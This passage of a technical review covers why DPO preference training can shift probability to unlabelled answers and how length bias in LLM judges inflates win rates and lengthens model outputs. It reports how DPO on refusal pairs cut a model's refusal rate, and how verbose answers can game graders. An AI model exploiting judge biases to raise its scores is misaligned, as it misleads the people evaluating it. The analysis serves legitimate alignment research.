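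Minimizing the DPO loss doesn't guarantee a KL penalty over all answers, even though DPO is derived from an objective that has one. Pipano and colleagues proved that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the labelled answers. Unlike a full KL divergence, this restricted penalty can be negative. If $t$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the answer's share of the penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The restricted penalty therefore favours cutting the probability of labelled answers. Under the policies that are optimal for this second objective, every labelled answer keeps at most 37% of its original probability, provided that some unlabelled answer has at least as high a reward.

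### Three answers and two contradictory labels

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and three possible answers. The data contain two contradictory labels, $y_1 \succ y_2$ and $y_2 \succ y_1$, and nobody has labelled $y_3$. Assume that the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability. If $m$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, the total loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m),$$

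which is lowest at $m = 0$. Any policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal, nonzero probability reaches this minimum. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) does, and so do (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.005, 0.005, 0.99).

Rafailov and colleagues also list (0, 0, 1) as a minimum, but this is true only as a limit. At (0, 0, 1) itself, both log-ratios are minus infinity, so their difference is undefined. The loss at $(p, p, 1-2p)$ is the same for every positive $p$, so policies arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1) also minimize it.

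Their Proposition 1 generalizes the example. It assumes that the log-probabilities of labelled answers can change without changing any of the margins, and that every prompt has at least one answer outside the data. The loss then has infinitely many minima that put probability on answers outside the data. One can be constructed from any minimum by lowering the probabilities of some labelled answers without changing the margins, and giving the freed probability to an unlabelled answer.

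Real datasets easily meet the condition about answers outside the data. The other condition always holds for ordinary pairs, because lowering the log-probabilities of all labelled answers to a prompt by the same amount leaves the margins between them unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues, however, describe this condition as harder to meet and give contradictory labels as one way to satisfy it.

The contradictory labels give the DPO loss a minimum. If the only label is $y_1 \succ y_2$, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum, so the proposition does not strictly apply. The problem remains, however. The policies (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.001, 0.989) have the same loss because both make $y_1$ ten times as likely as $y_2$, even though the second gives almost all the probability to the unlabelled answer. IPO's loss has a minimum without contradictory labels, because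 it is lowest at a fixed margin, which infinitely many policies achieve.

### The tree experiment

Rafailov and colleagues then tested whether training moves probability to unlabelled answers. They built a small tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each from three options. This gives 27 possible paths, just as a language with three tokens has 27 possible three-token answers. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences step by step.

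They first fine-tuned the network on three demonstration paths, then trained it with DPO, IPO and SLiC on a single preference between two of those paths, using betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the preference data, often concentrating it on a few of them. Both labelled paths, including the preferred one, could lose much of their probability.

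The results were noisy. In one DPO run with a beta of 0.1, the preferred path kept much of its probability, and three repeats again gave erratic curves. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem is under-determined, so different runs reach different solutions. That is a reasonable reading, but they deliberately made the data scarce, and we can't tell from a single pair how much drift to expect with tens of thousands. The experiment does show that drift can occur without a biased judge or any difference in length, since every path has three steps.

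### Why chosen answers can lose probability

In language models, chosen answers often become less likely during DPO, along with the rejected ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both probabilities falling in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the combined probability of the two answers gradually declines, and infers that probability has moved to out-of-distribution answers.

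That inference holds only if answers similar to the one losing probability also lose it, as *Rethinking DPO* assumes they do. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, so even losing all of it would free almost nothing for other answers.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so these answers resemble samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio of the chosen answers is then approximately

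$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The average log-ratio over the reference model's answers is the forward KL divergence with a minus sign. The KL divergence in the training objective averages over the policy's answers instead. Because a KL divergence can't be negative, the average log-ratio starts at zero and falls below it as the model moves away from the reference. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average log-ratio is then about −0.09, even though the most common answer has become more likely.

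When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this forward KL, the win rates again rose and then fell. Performance therefore improved with some decline in the chosen answers' probability but worsened with a larger one. However, the formula describes only an average, so it doesn't show which answers gain probability.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) studies how training can favour unlabelled answers. It uses "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss falls. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

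To find the cause, they reduced the task to one prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, No with a leading space |
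| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other forms of sure |

The largest fall in probability was harmless, because the probability went to the same word in a different form, but in some smaller falls it went to the opposite answer. The same problem appeared when Razin and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, so the forward-KL argument can't be the whole explanation.

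Their theory explains the effect by how a language model represents tokens as vectors. The model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and a token's logit, or raw score, is the inner product of this hidden vector and the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". If those two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, including their common meaning.

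Made-up numbers show the result. Let No be (2, 0), Never (2, 1) and Yes (−2, −1). The difference between No and Never is (0, −1). Moving the hidden vector two units in this direction leaves No's logit unchanged, lowers Never's by 2 and raises Yes's by 2:

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability after | 0.32 | 0.006 | 0.67 |

No is now about 52 times as likely as Never, up from 7 times, so the loss has improved. But the model's most likely answer has become Yes. (Real training also changes the token vectors, which this example keeps fixed.)

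For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES from the hidden vectors. They trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The higher a subset's scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, while in subsets with low scores it rose. The loss was the same throughout, so its form alone doesn't determine whether chosen answers become less likely.

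The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In the datasets they built this way, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so the pairs resembled "No over Never". The model had written both answers, so training on a model's own output doesn't prevent the problem. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate instead.

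Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, examined how far the likelihood of chosen answers can fall before quality suffers. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC, and used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of other language models. The best checkpoints did not have the highest likelihood for chosen answers or the widest gap between chosen and rejected answers, but usually lay between these extremes. A slightly lower likelihood went with more varied output and better scores, while a higher likelihood went with better recall of facts.

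Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the fall in likelihood had gone too far. With DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them, rose and then dropped. The turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' total share of the probability shrank and the output became more random. These are correlations across training runs, and beta and training time affect many things besides the likelihood of the chosen answers.

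These results suggest that a falling likelihood is a poor measure of harm unless one also knows which answers became more likely. The risk may be greater in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning. DPO does not always have this effect, since the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model improved greatly on AIME during its DPO stage.

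### Token scores as estimates of future reward

Rafailov and colleagues offer another explanation, at the level of individual tokens. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value estimates the total reward from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. In a language model, the action is choosing the next token, and the model's logits multiplied by beta can serve as Q-values.

The value $V$ of the text so far then depends on every possible next token. Let $A(z)$ be the reward for choosing token $z$ plus the value of the text after adding it. Then

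$$V = \beta\log\sum_{z}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{A(z)/\beta}.$$

The sum includes tokens that never follow this text in the training data, and their values are guesses. These guesses affect $V$, which affects the values of earlier positions. Researchers call building estimates from other estimates "bootstrapping". It is a familiar problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an action can look better than it is because the data contain no trial of it to correct the estimate.

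Beta determines how much a single overestimate matters. Suppose the reference model gives an unseen token a 1% chance, and the model wrongly estimates its value as 2, while all the other tokens have a value of 1.

| Beta | $V$ | Policy's probability of the unseen token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1.54 | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.95 | nearly 100% |

$V$ is close to the average value under the reference model when beta is large, and approaches the highest value of any token when beta is small. A small beta therefore biases the estimate upward and can let one error dominate it. This would explain how a model can rank stored answers correctly but write poor answers itself, since the errors are in the values of tokens that the stored answers don't contain.

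This account is an interpretation that Rafailov and colleagues don't test separately. DPO never computes $V$ as a training target, and the equation holds for any policy if one defines the token rewards to match. The equation shows how an overestimate could do damage when beta is small, but it doesn't show that training produces overestimates.

### Does training actually choose these solutions?

The under-determination argument has a similar gap. It shows that a policy can shift probability to unlabelled answers without increasing the loss, but gradient descent starts from the reference model and may never produce that shift. In the three-answer example, if each answer starts with probability one third, the gradients from the two contradictory labels cancel, so the policy stays where it is and never approaches (0, 0, 1).

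With a single, consistently labelled pair, DPO training moves the policy towards the chosen answer rather than an unlabelled one. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) proves that if every answer has its own adjustable logit, a DPO step changes the logits of the two labelled answers by equal and opposite amounts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds, in a one-step analysis, that an answer absent from the data gets no update. If three answers start with equal probability, raising the chosen logit by 1 and lowering the rejected one by 1 gives probabilities of 0.67 for the chosen answer, 0.09 for the rejected one and 0.24 for the unlabelled one. The unlabelled answer can gain for a while if the rejected answer was initially more likely than the chosen one, but the chosen answer always gains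 too.

The kind of drift seen in experiments therefore requires a link between different answers, which language models have because all their answers share the same parameters. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) demonstrates this with a "bag-of-words" model, which gives each token the same score wherever it appears. Training this model with DPO moves probability away from the chosen answer and towards sequences made up only of the tokens that best distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one.

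Suppose a model with a vocabulary of A, B and C is trained with AAB as the chosen answer and ABB as the rejected one. The chosen answer has one more A and one fewer B, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. If all three scores start equal, and A's rises by 2 while B's falls by 2, the probability of AAB drops from 0.037 to 0.012. The probability of AAA, which nobody labelled, rises from 0.037 to 0.65.

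Theory also gives some idea of which of the many solutions training selects. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a linear approximation of a neural network near its starting point, assuming that the network can order every pair correctly. Training then converges to the direction that achieves a given minimum margin with the smallest change in parameters. But a small change in parameters can still greatly change the probability of an unlabelled answer.

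*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that lowering the probability of the rejected answer can raise the probability of an answer that was already likely under the fine-tuned model, even if that answer is wrong. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarizes a related result by Ren and Sutherland, the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down rejected answers concentrates probability on the most likely token at each position. This drift may do little harm if the model's existing tendencies are good, but it can also strengthen a bad tendency that the labels never favoured.

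Together, these findings suggest that the loss allows drift, and that the shared parameters and the starting model determine its direction. Drift is therefore likely with some datasets and models, but not inevitable.

### When the model can't express the right reward

Another theory is that the model has too little freedom rather than too much. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can take any distribution over answers. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study what happens when it can't in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The intuition, which Gopalan gives in the conference talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, is that a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters can't adjust the probability of every possible answer independently.

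If no setting of the parameters expresses the true reward, which statisticians call misspecification, DPO finds the closest implicit reward that the model can express. Pairs of answers that occur more often in the data count for more in determining which reward is closest.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers and one parameter, $\theta$. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the second answer is best. The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

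Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. The judges correctly prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$. With a beta of 1, the fit gives $\theta \approx 1$ and probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The second answer, which is the best, has lost most of its probability, and the average reward has fallen to about 0.85. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and second answers instead, $\theta$ is about −0.5 and the average reward rises to 1.2. The two cases have the same true preferences and differ only in how often each pair is compared.

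Scarce data, poor coverage and the details of gradient descent can't explain the failure here, because the data are unlimited, the labels follow the true rewards, the starting model gives every answer a reasonable probability, and DPO finds its exact optimum. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would not make this policy worse, because the second stage maximizes the average reward over all the answers the policy writes, minus the KL penalty.

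This theory and the under-determination argument can both be true of a large model. The model may have enough parameters for many policies to fit its training pairs, but too few for any of them to fit the true reward by giving every other answer the right probability. The one-parameter example doesn't show how large the error from having too few parameters is in practice.

Gopalan and colleagues developed AuxDPO to correct for misspecification. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each labelled answer to account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The improvement fits their theory, though the extra numbers might also help in other ways, such as by compensating for labelling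 errors.

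## Length bias in the judges that label and grade answers

Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO can go wrong even when every label follows the true reward. Real labels come from judges, who may favour an answer partly because it is long. Judges also grade the finished models, so the same preference can affect both what a model learns and how well it scores.

### What counts as length bias

Length bias is a judge's preference for the longer of two equally good answers. One way to write it is to add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model:

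$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2) + \lambda\,(|y_1| - |y_2|)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the quality of an answer, including the value of everything useful in it, and $\lambda$ is the judge's length bias per token. If $\lambda$ is 0.005, the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time when they differ by 100 tokens. An unbiased judge has $\lambda = 0$, and a judge with a negative $\lambda$ picks the shorter one more often.

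A correlation between length and preference isn't enough to infer $\lambda$, because quality may also rise with length. Park and colleagues cite a study of 13-billion-parameter models in which the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in their answers. That could be length bias, but the models that used more distinct tokens may also have written better answers.

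It is sometimes easy to tell whether a judge's preference for a longer answer is a bias. A judge should prefer a full explanation to the same explanation cut off partway through, and should prefer a longer answer if it contains more of the facts the user needs. Preferring a longer answer that only repeats itself is a bias.

Padding is harder to identify when it consists of true statements. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, several chatbots name Jupiter and then give its diameter, mass and composition. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) compares such replies with a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest one that raters still find correct, clear and sufficient, which in this case is "Jupiter". By that standard the diameter is padding, though it would belong in an answer to "Tell me about Jupiter". The prompt therefore determines which extra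 facts count towards $q$.

The clearest evidence of length bias comes from an experiment by Chiang and Lee, which Borisov and colleagues cite, with questions that needed no calculation. GPT-4, acting as judge, systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to explain why longer answers win. They assume that the quality a judge perceives has two parts:

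$$Q(y \mid x) \propto D(y \mid x) + H(y \mid x).$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers traits such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. It tends to grow with length, but repetition does not increase it.

They tested this on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. GPT-4 wrote answers under various prompts, and a GPT-4 judge compared them with GPT-4's ordinary answers. Prompts for detailed answers gave a win rate of about 66%, and prompts for concise ones gave about 16%. But the judge's preference evidently depended on more than length, because pasting the same answer three times, which added length but no information, brought the win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also had a win rate below 50%.

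The split doesn't show whether the judge is biased, because a preference for higher $H$ is a bias only when the extra information doesn't help the user, and entropy doesn't measure whether it helps. People in the same study also preferred the detailed answers, giving them a win rate of 62% against 11% for the concise ones. People therefore share some of GPT-4's preference for long answers, whether or not that preference is justified.

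### The judge as labeller and as grader

A labeller chooses the preferred answer in each training pair, so its biases become part of what the model learns. A grader compares the trained model's answers with others, so its biases affect how well training seems to have worked. Replacing the grader changes the reported win rate but not the model.

People labelled the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the TL;DR summaries, and in both datasets the chosen answers are slightly longer on average. *UltraFeedback* instead used GPT-4, which scored four answers from different models to each of 64,000 prompts on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes. Most DPO studies use a version that takes the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. This gives 61,100 training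 pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

Choosing the best of four answers, rather than the better of two, widens any length gap between chosen and rejected answers. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and correlate with length at 0.2, and that answers to the same prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words. These figures are invented, not measured from UltraFeedback. The best of four scores 1.03 standard deviations above average, and the other three average 0.34 below. The chosen answer is then about 27 words longer than the rejected one on average, compared with about 23 words if each prompt had only two answers.

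Even a measured gap wouldn't show how much of it is bias. In this example, the correlation of 0.2 could arise because stronger models write answers that are both longer and better. The dataset's paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), reports that its answers are the longest on average among the datasets it compares, but DPO responds to length differences within pairs, which an overall average doesn't reveal.

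Not every set of labels favours longer answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers, whether people or an AI had ranked them.

The labeller strongly affects the result. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared training on UltraFeedback answers from only the highest-, middle- or lowest-scoring models. The results suggested that GPT-4's choices between answers mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them. A new labeller can also reverse the preference between two answers that haven't changed. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* relabelled UltraFeedback with PairRM, a model that compares answers, so that the same judge had labelled all its training data.

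Using the same judge to label training data and grade answers can hide a length bias. If GPT-4 prefers longer answers, the model may learn from its labels to write them, and GPT-4 may then give those answers higher grades. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) trained on GPT-4's UltraFeedback labels and used GPT-4 to grade the chat answers, but reported a win rate adjusted for length.

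### How newer judges treat length

Much of the evidence that judges favor longer answers comes from GPT-4 and older reward models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five later models on two kinds of answer pairs. Each of the 50 expansion pairs matches a base answer, averaging 64 words, with a longer version, averaging 178 words, meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, so a judge that always calls a tie scores zero.

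Each of the 25 truncation pairs contains a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The longer answer is better in these pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks it.

| Judge | Expansion bias, plain prompt | Expansion bias, step-by-step prompt | Truncation accuracy, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
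| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 1.00 |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would also do well on the truncation pairs, so the two tests are mainly useful together. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o preferred complete answers to truncated ones without favouring expanded ones, at least with the plain prompt. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, all five judges leaned towards the longer answer, so the bias depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

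With only 50 pairs, the standard error of a bias score can be as high as 0.14, so the scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no bias. Chance is unlikely to explain the higher scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs, and in 16 of the 50 its "expanded" answer was shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, but they don't isolate the effect of padding. The runs date from April to June 2025, so they are weak evidence about the judges available in late 2026.

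Reward models show a sharper change. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, one concise and one verbose. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct answers 171, and the verbose correct answers 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

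An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but it often picked the correct answer when that answer was verbose, because the model was responding to length. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect, so that a concise wrong answer beats a long correct one.

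One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, also shows why correlation is a poor measure of bias. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, its scores still rose with length, though the rank correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. A reward model can penalize verbosity in mathematics and still score longer answers higher overall, perhaps because many longer answers are better.

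Fein and colleagues reduced the bias, whether toward longer or shorter answers, without retraining. They took the average difference between a reward model's hidden vectors for verbose and concise correct answers, then removed that direction from the vectors before the model computed its score. DeBERTa's correlation with length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method needs access to the judge's internal vectors, which closed models such as GPT-4o don't provide.

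Preference labels from a newer judge could therefore push a model toward longer or shorter answers. GPT-4o, which labelled the Tülu 3 pairs, was close to neutral with one prompt and favoured longer answers with another. A reward model that penalizes verbosity could produce labels that teach a model to be too brief. Pairs built without a judge can also have a length bias. For many Olmo 3 pairs, a large model wrote the chosen answer and a small model wrote the rejected one, so any difference in how much the two models write becomes a length gap in the data.

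### The length-controlled win rate

In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and picks the better answer to each. The raw win rate is easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

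Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the model wins is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms capture the general strength of the two models. The middle term captures the effect of length. In it, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences and $\phi_{m,b}$ is a coefficient fitted for each model. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, extra words hardly change the prediction. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently.

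After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. This estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Suppose that on one instruction the other terms add up to −0.5, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 53%, compared with 38% without the length term.

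With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for more or less detail. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also like long answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction removed length bias.

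The main weakness is that the regression only sees length. If a model writes longer answers where it has more useful things to say, some of their real value ends up in the length term and disappears with it. Hu and colleagues tested this by having people judge GPT-4's answers under three prompts, the last of which asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical:

| Prompt | Human win rate | Raw AlpacaEval | Length-controlled |
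|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate is much closer to the human win rate than the length-controlled one is in all three rows. This doesn't contradict the Chatbot Arena result, which concerns the ranking of many different models, whereas here one model changes how much it writes. The length-controlled win rate estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. These rows show that it is not an estimate of what people prefer, since users have to read the answers at their actual lengths.

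The correction also does not address other biases. In Soumik's tests, four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content, and formatting had a larger effect than length. If training makes answers both longer and more heavily formatted, removing the length term may leave much of the formatting's effect in place.

The length correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only good ones of about the baseline's length. The raw win rate fell to 3.7%, as it should have, but the regression attributed the poor results to shortness and raised the rate to 25.9%. Penalizing large length coefficients lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

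Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length in the first place. They had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length ranges, up to 1,000 words, and compared each model's answer with the baseline from the same range. They applied this to Tülu 2, an earlier family of open models, before and after DPO:

| Model size | Average length before and after DPO | Gain in raw win rate | Gain at matched length |
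|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the gain from DPO remained, so longer answers account for only part of the improvement. A weakness of this method is that a baseline answer GPT-4 has lengthened or shortened to fit a word count may be worse than the one it would write without a set length.

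### Which way a biased grader distorts the curve

How do these biases affect the evidence for overoptimization? Suppose the measured win rate $W$ is the true win rate $Q$ plus an amount proportional to the average length $L$ of the model's answers:

$$W = Q + kL.$$

The baseline answers stay the same throughout, so only the length of the trained model's answers matters. If $k$ is positive and answers grow longer as the KL divergence grows, $W$ falls more slowly than $Q$. The measured peak also comes too late. At that peak, $W$ is flat and $kL$ is still rising, so $Q$ must already be falling.

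For example, suppose the true win rate falls from 60% to 50% while the answers grow longer. A grader biased toward longer answers might add 2 points at the start and 7 at the end, so the measured win rate would fall from 62% to 57%, half the true drop. With an equally strong bias against longer answers, the measured fall would be from 58% to 43%, and there could be a measured decline even if true quality hadn't changed.

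In Park and colleagues' experiments with standard DPO, smaller betas, which allow more KL divergence, gave longer answers. So if GPT-4 Turbo favours longer summaries, the 2024 win-rate curves understate how much quality fell after the peak. They would also overstate the gain before the peak if answers were already getting longer by then.

The size of this error depends on what the extra text contains. Hu and colleagues' GPT-4 judge scored detailed answers higher but repetitive ones lower, so it would give little undeserved credit to a model that lengthens its answers by repeating itself. Their test used chat instructions, and a judge may treat length differently in a summary, which is supposed to be short.

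A replication with a newer judge could err in the other direction, so it should first test the judge on padded and truncated answers from the same task. The length-controlled win rate isn't a neutral substitute, because it can exaggerate a decline in models whose answers grow longer if it removes credit for useful detail as well as padding.

This doubt does not apply to the decline that Nguyen and colleagues measured, because they used the same gold reward model to label and grade the answers.

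## How a small length bias in the labels becomes much longer answers

Even a slight length bias in the labels can greatly lengthen a model's answers. Park and colleagues measured this effect for DPO in March 2024, in what they believe was the first study of the problem for direct alignment algorithms. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and on the TL;DR summaries. In both datasets, the chosen answers are only a few tokens longer than the rejected ones:

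| Dataset | Chosen, average tokens | Rejected, average tokens | Gap | Standard deviation, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 79.6 | 75.7 | 5% | 74.0 |
| TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 8% | 13.9 |

The gaps are small compared with how much lengths vary. If the two lengths in a pair were independent and normally distributed, the chosen summary would be longer in only about 56% of TL;DR pairs.

After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than almost anything in the preference data. Park and colleagues sampled 256 answers for each of three betas (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05), and smaller betas gave longer answers. On HH with a beta of 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, or about 130 updates, while the learning rate was still warming up.

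Lu, Li and colleagues describe a similar run in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. After DPO, their Pythia 2.8B averaged 250 tokens on HH and 54 on TL;DR, about 3.1 and 1.4 times the average length of the chosen answers in Park's table, so the size of the effect varies between runs.

Some sample answers from Park and colleagues show what the extra text can contain. When a user asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck, the SFT model answered "No," while the DPO model wrote more than 100 words, including a suggestion to buy the driver's manual and a remark about plastic packaging. In another case, the DPO model wrote two summaries of a post about a husband of 17 years, and both called him a boyfriend of two years. Park and colleagues chose these examples to show their length-regularized model at its best, so the examples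 aren't typical.

### From a few tokens to many

A gap of three or four tokens can double the length of the answers partly because the chosen answers are longer on average throughout the dataset. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) cites a finding by Moya and colleagues that, from the first gradient step, preference optimization starts to learn any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected answers. Park's runs used batches of 128 pairs. If lengths were independent, the chosen answers would be longer on average in about 94% of TL;DR batches and in about 66% of batches from HH, where lengths vary much more.

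To see how far training pushes towards longer answers, consider the best policy for the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model writes both answers in every pair, their lengths are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the judge's reward rises by a small amount $\lambda$ per token.

If two answers differ by $\Delta$ tokens, the judge picks the longer one with probability $\sigma(\lambda\Delta)$, or roughly $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\lambda\Delta$. The chosen answer is then longer than the rejected one by $\tfrac12\lambda\Delta^2$ on average. Since $\Delta^2$ averages $2s^2$, the length gap in the data is

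$$g \approx \lambda s^2.$$

The best policy multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{\lambda |y|/\beta}$. Reweighting a normal distribution in this way raises its mean by $\lambda s^2/\beta$, so

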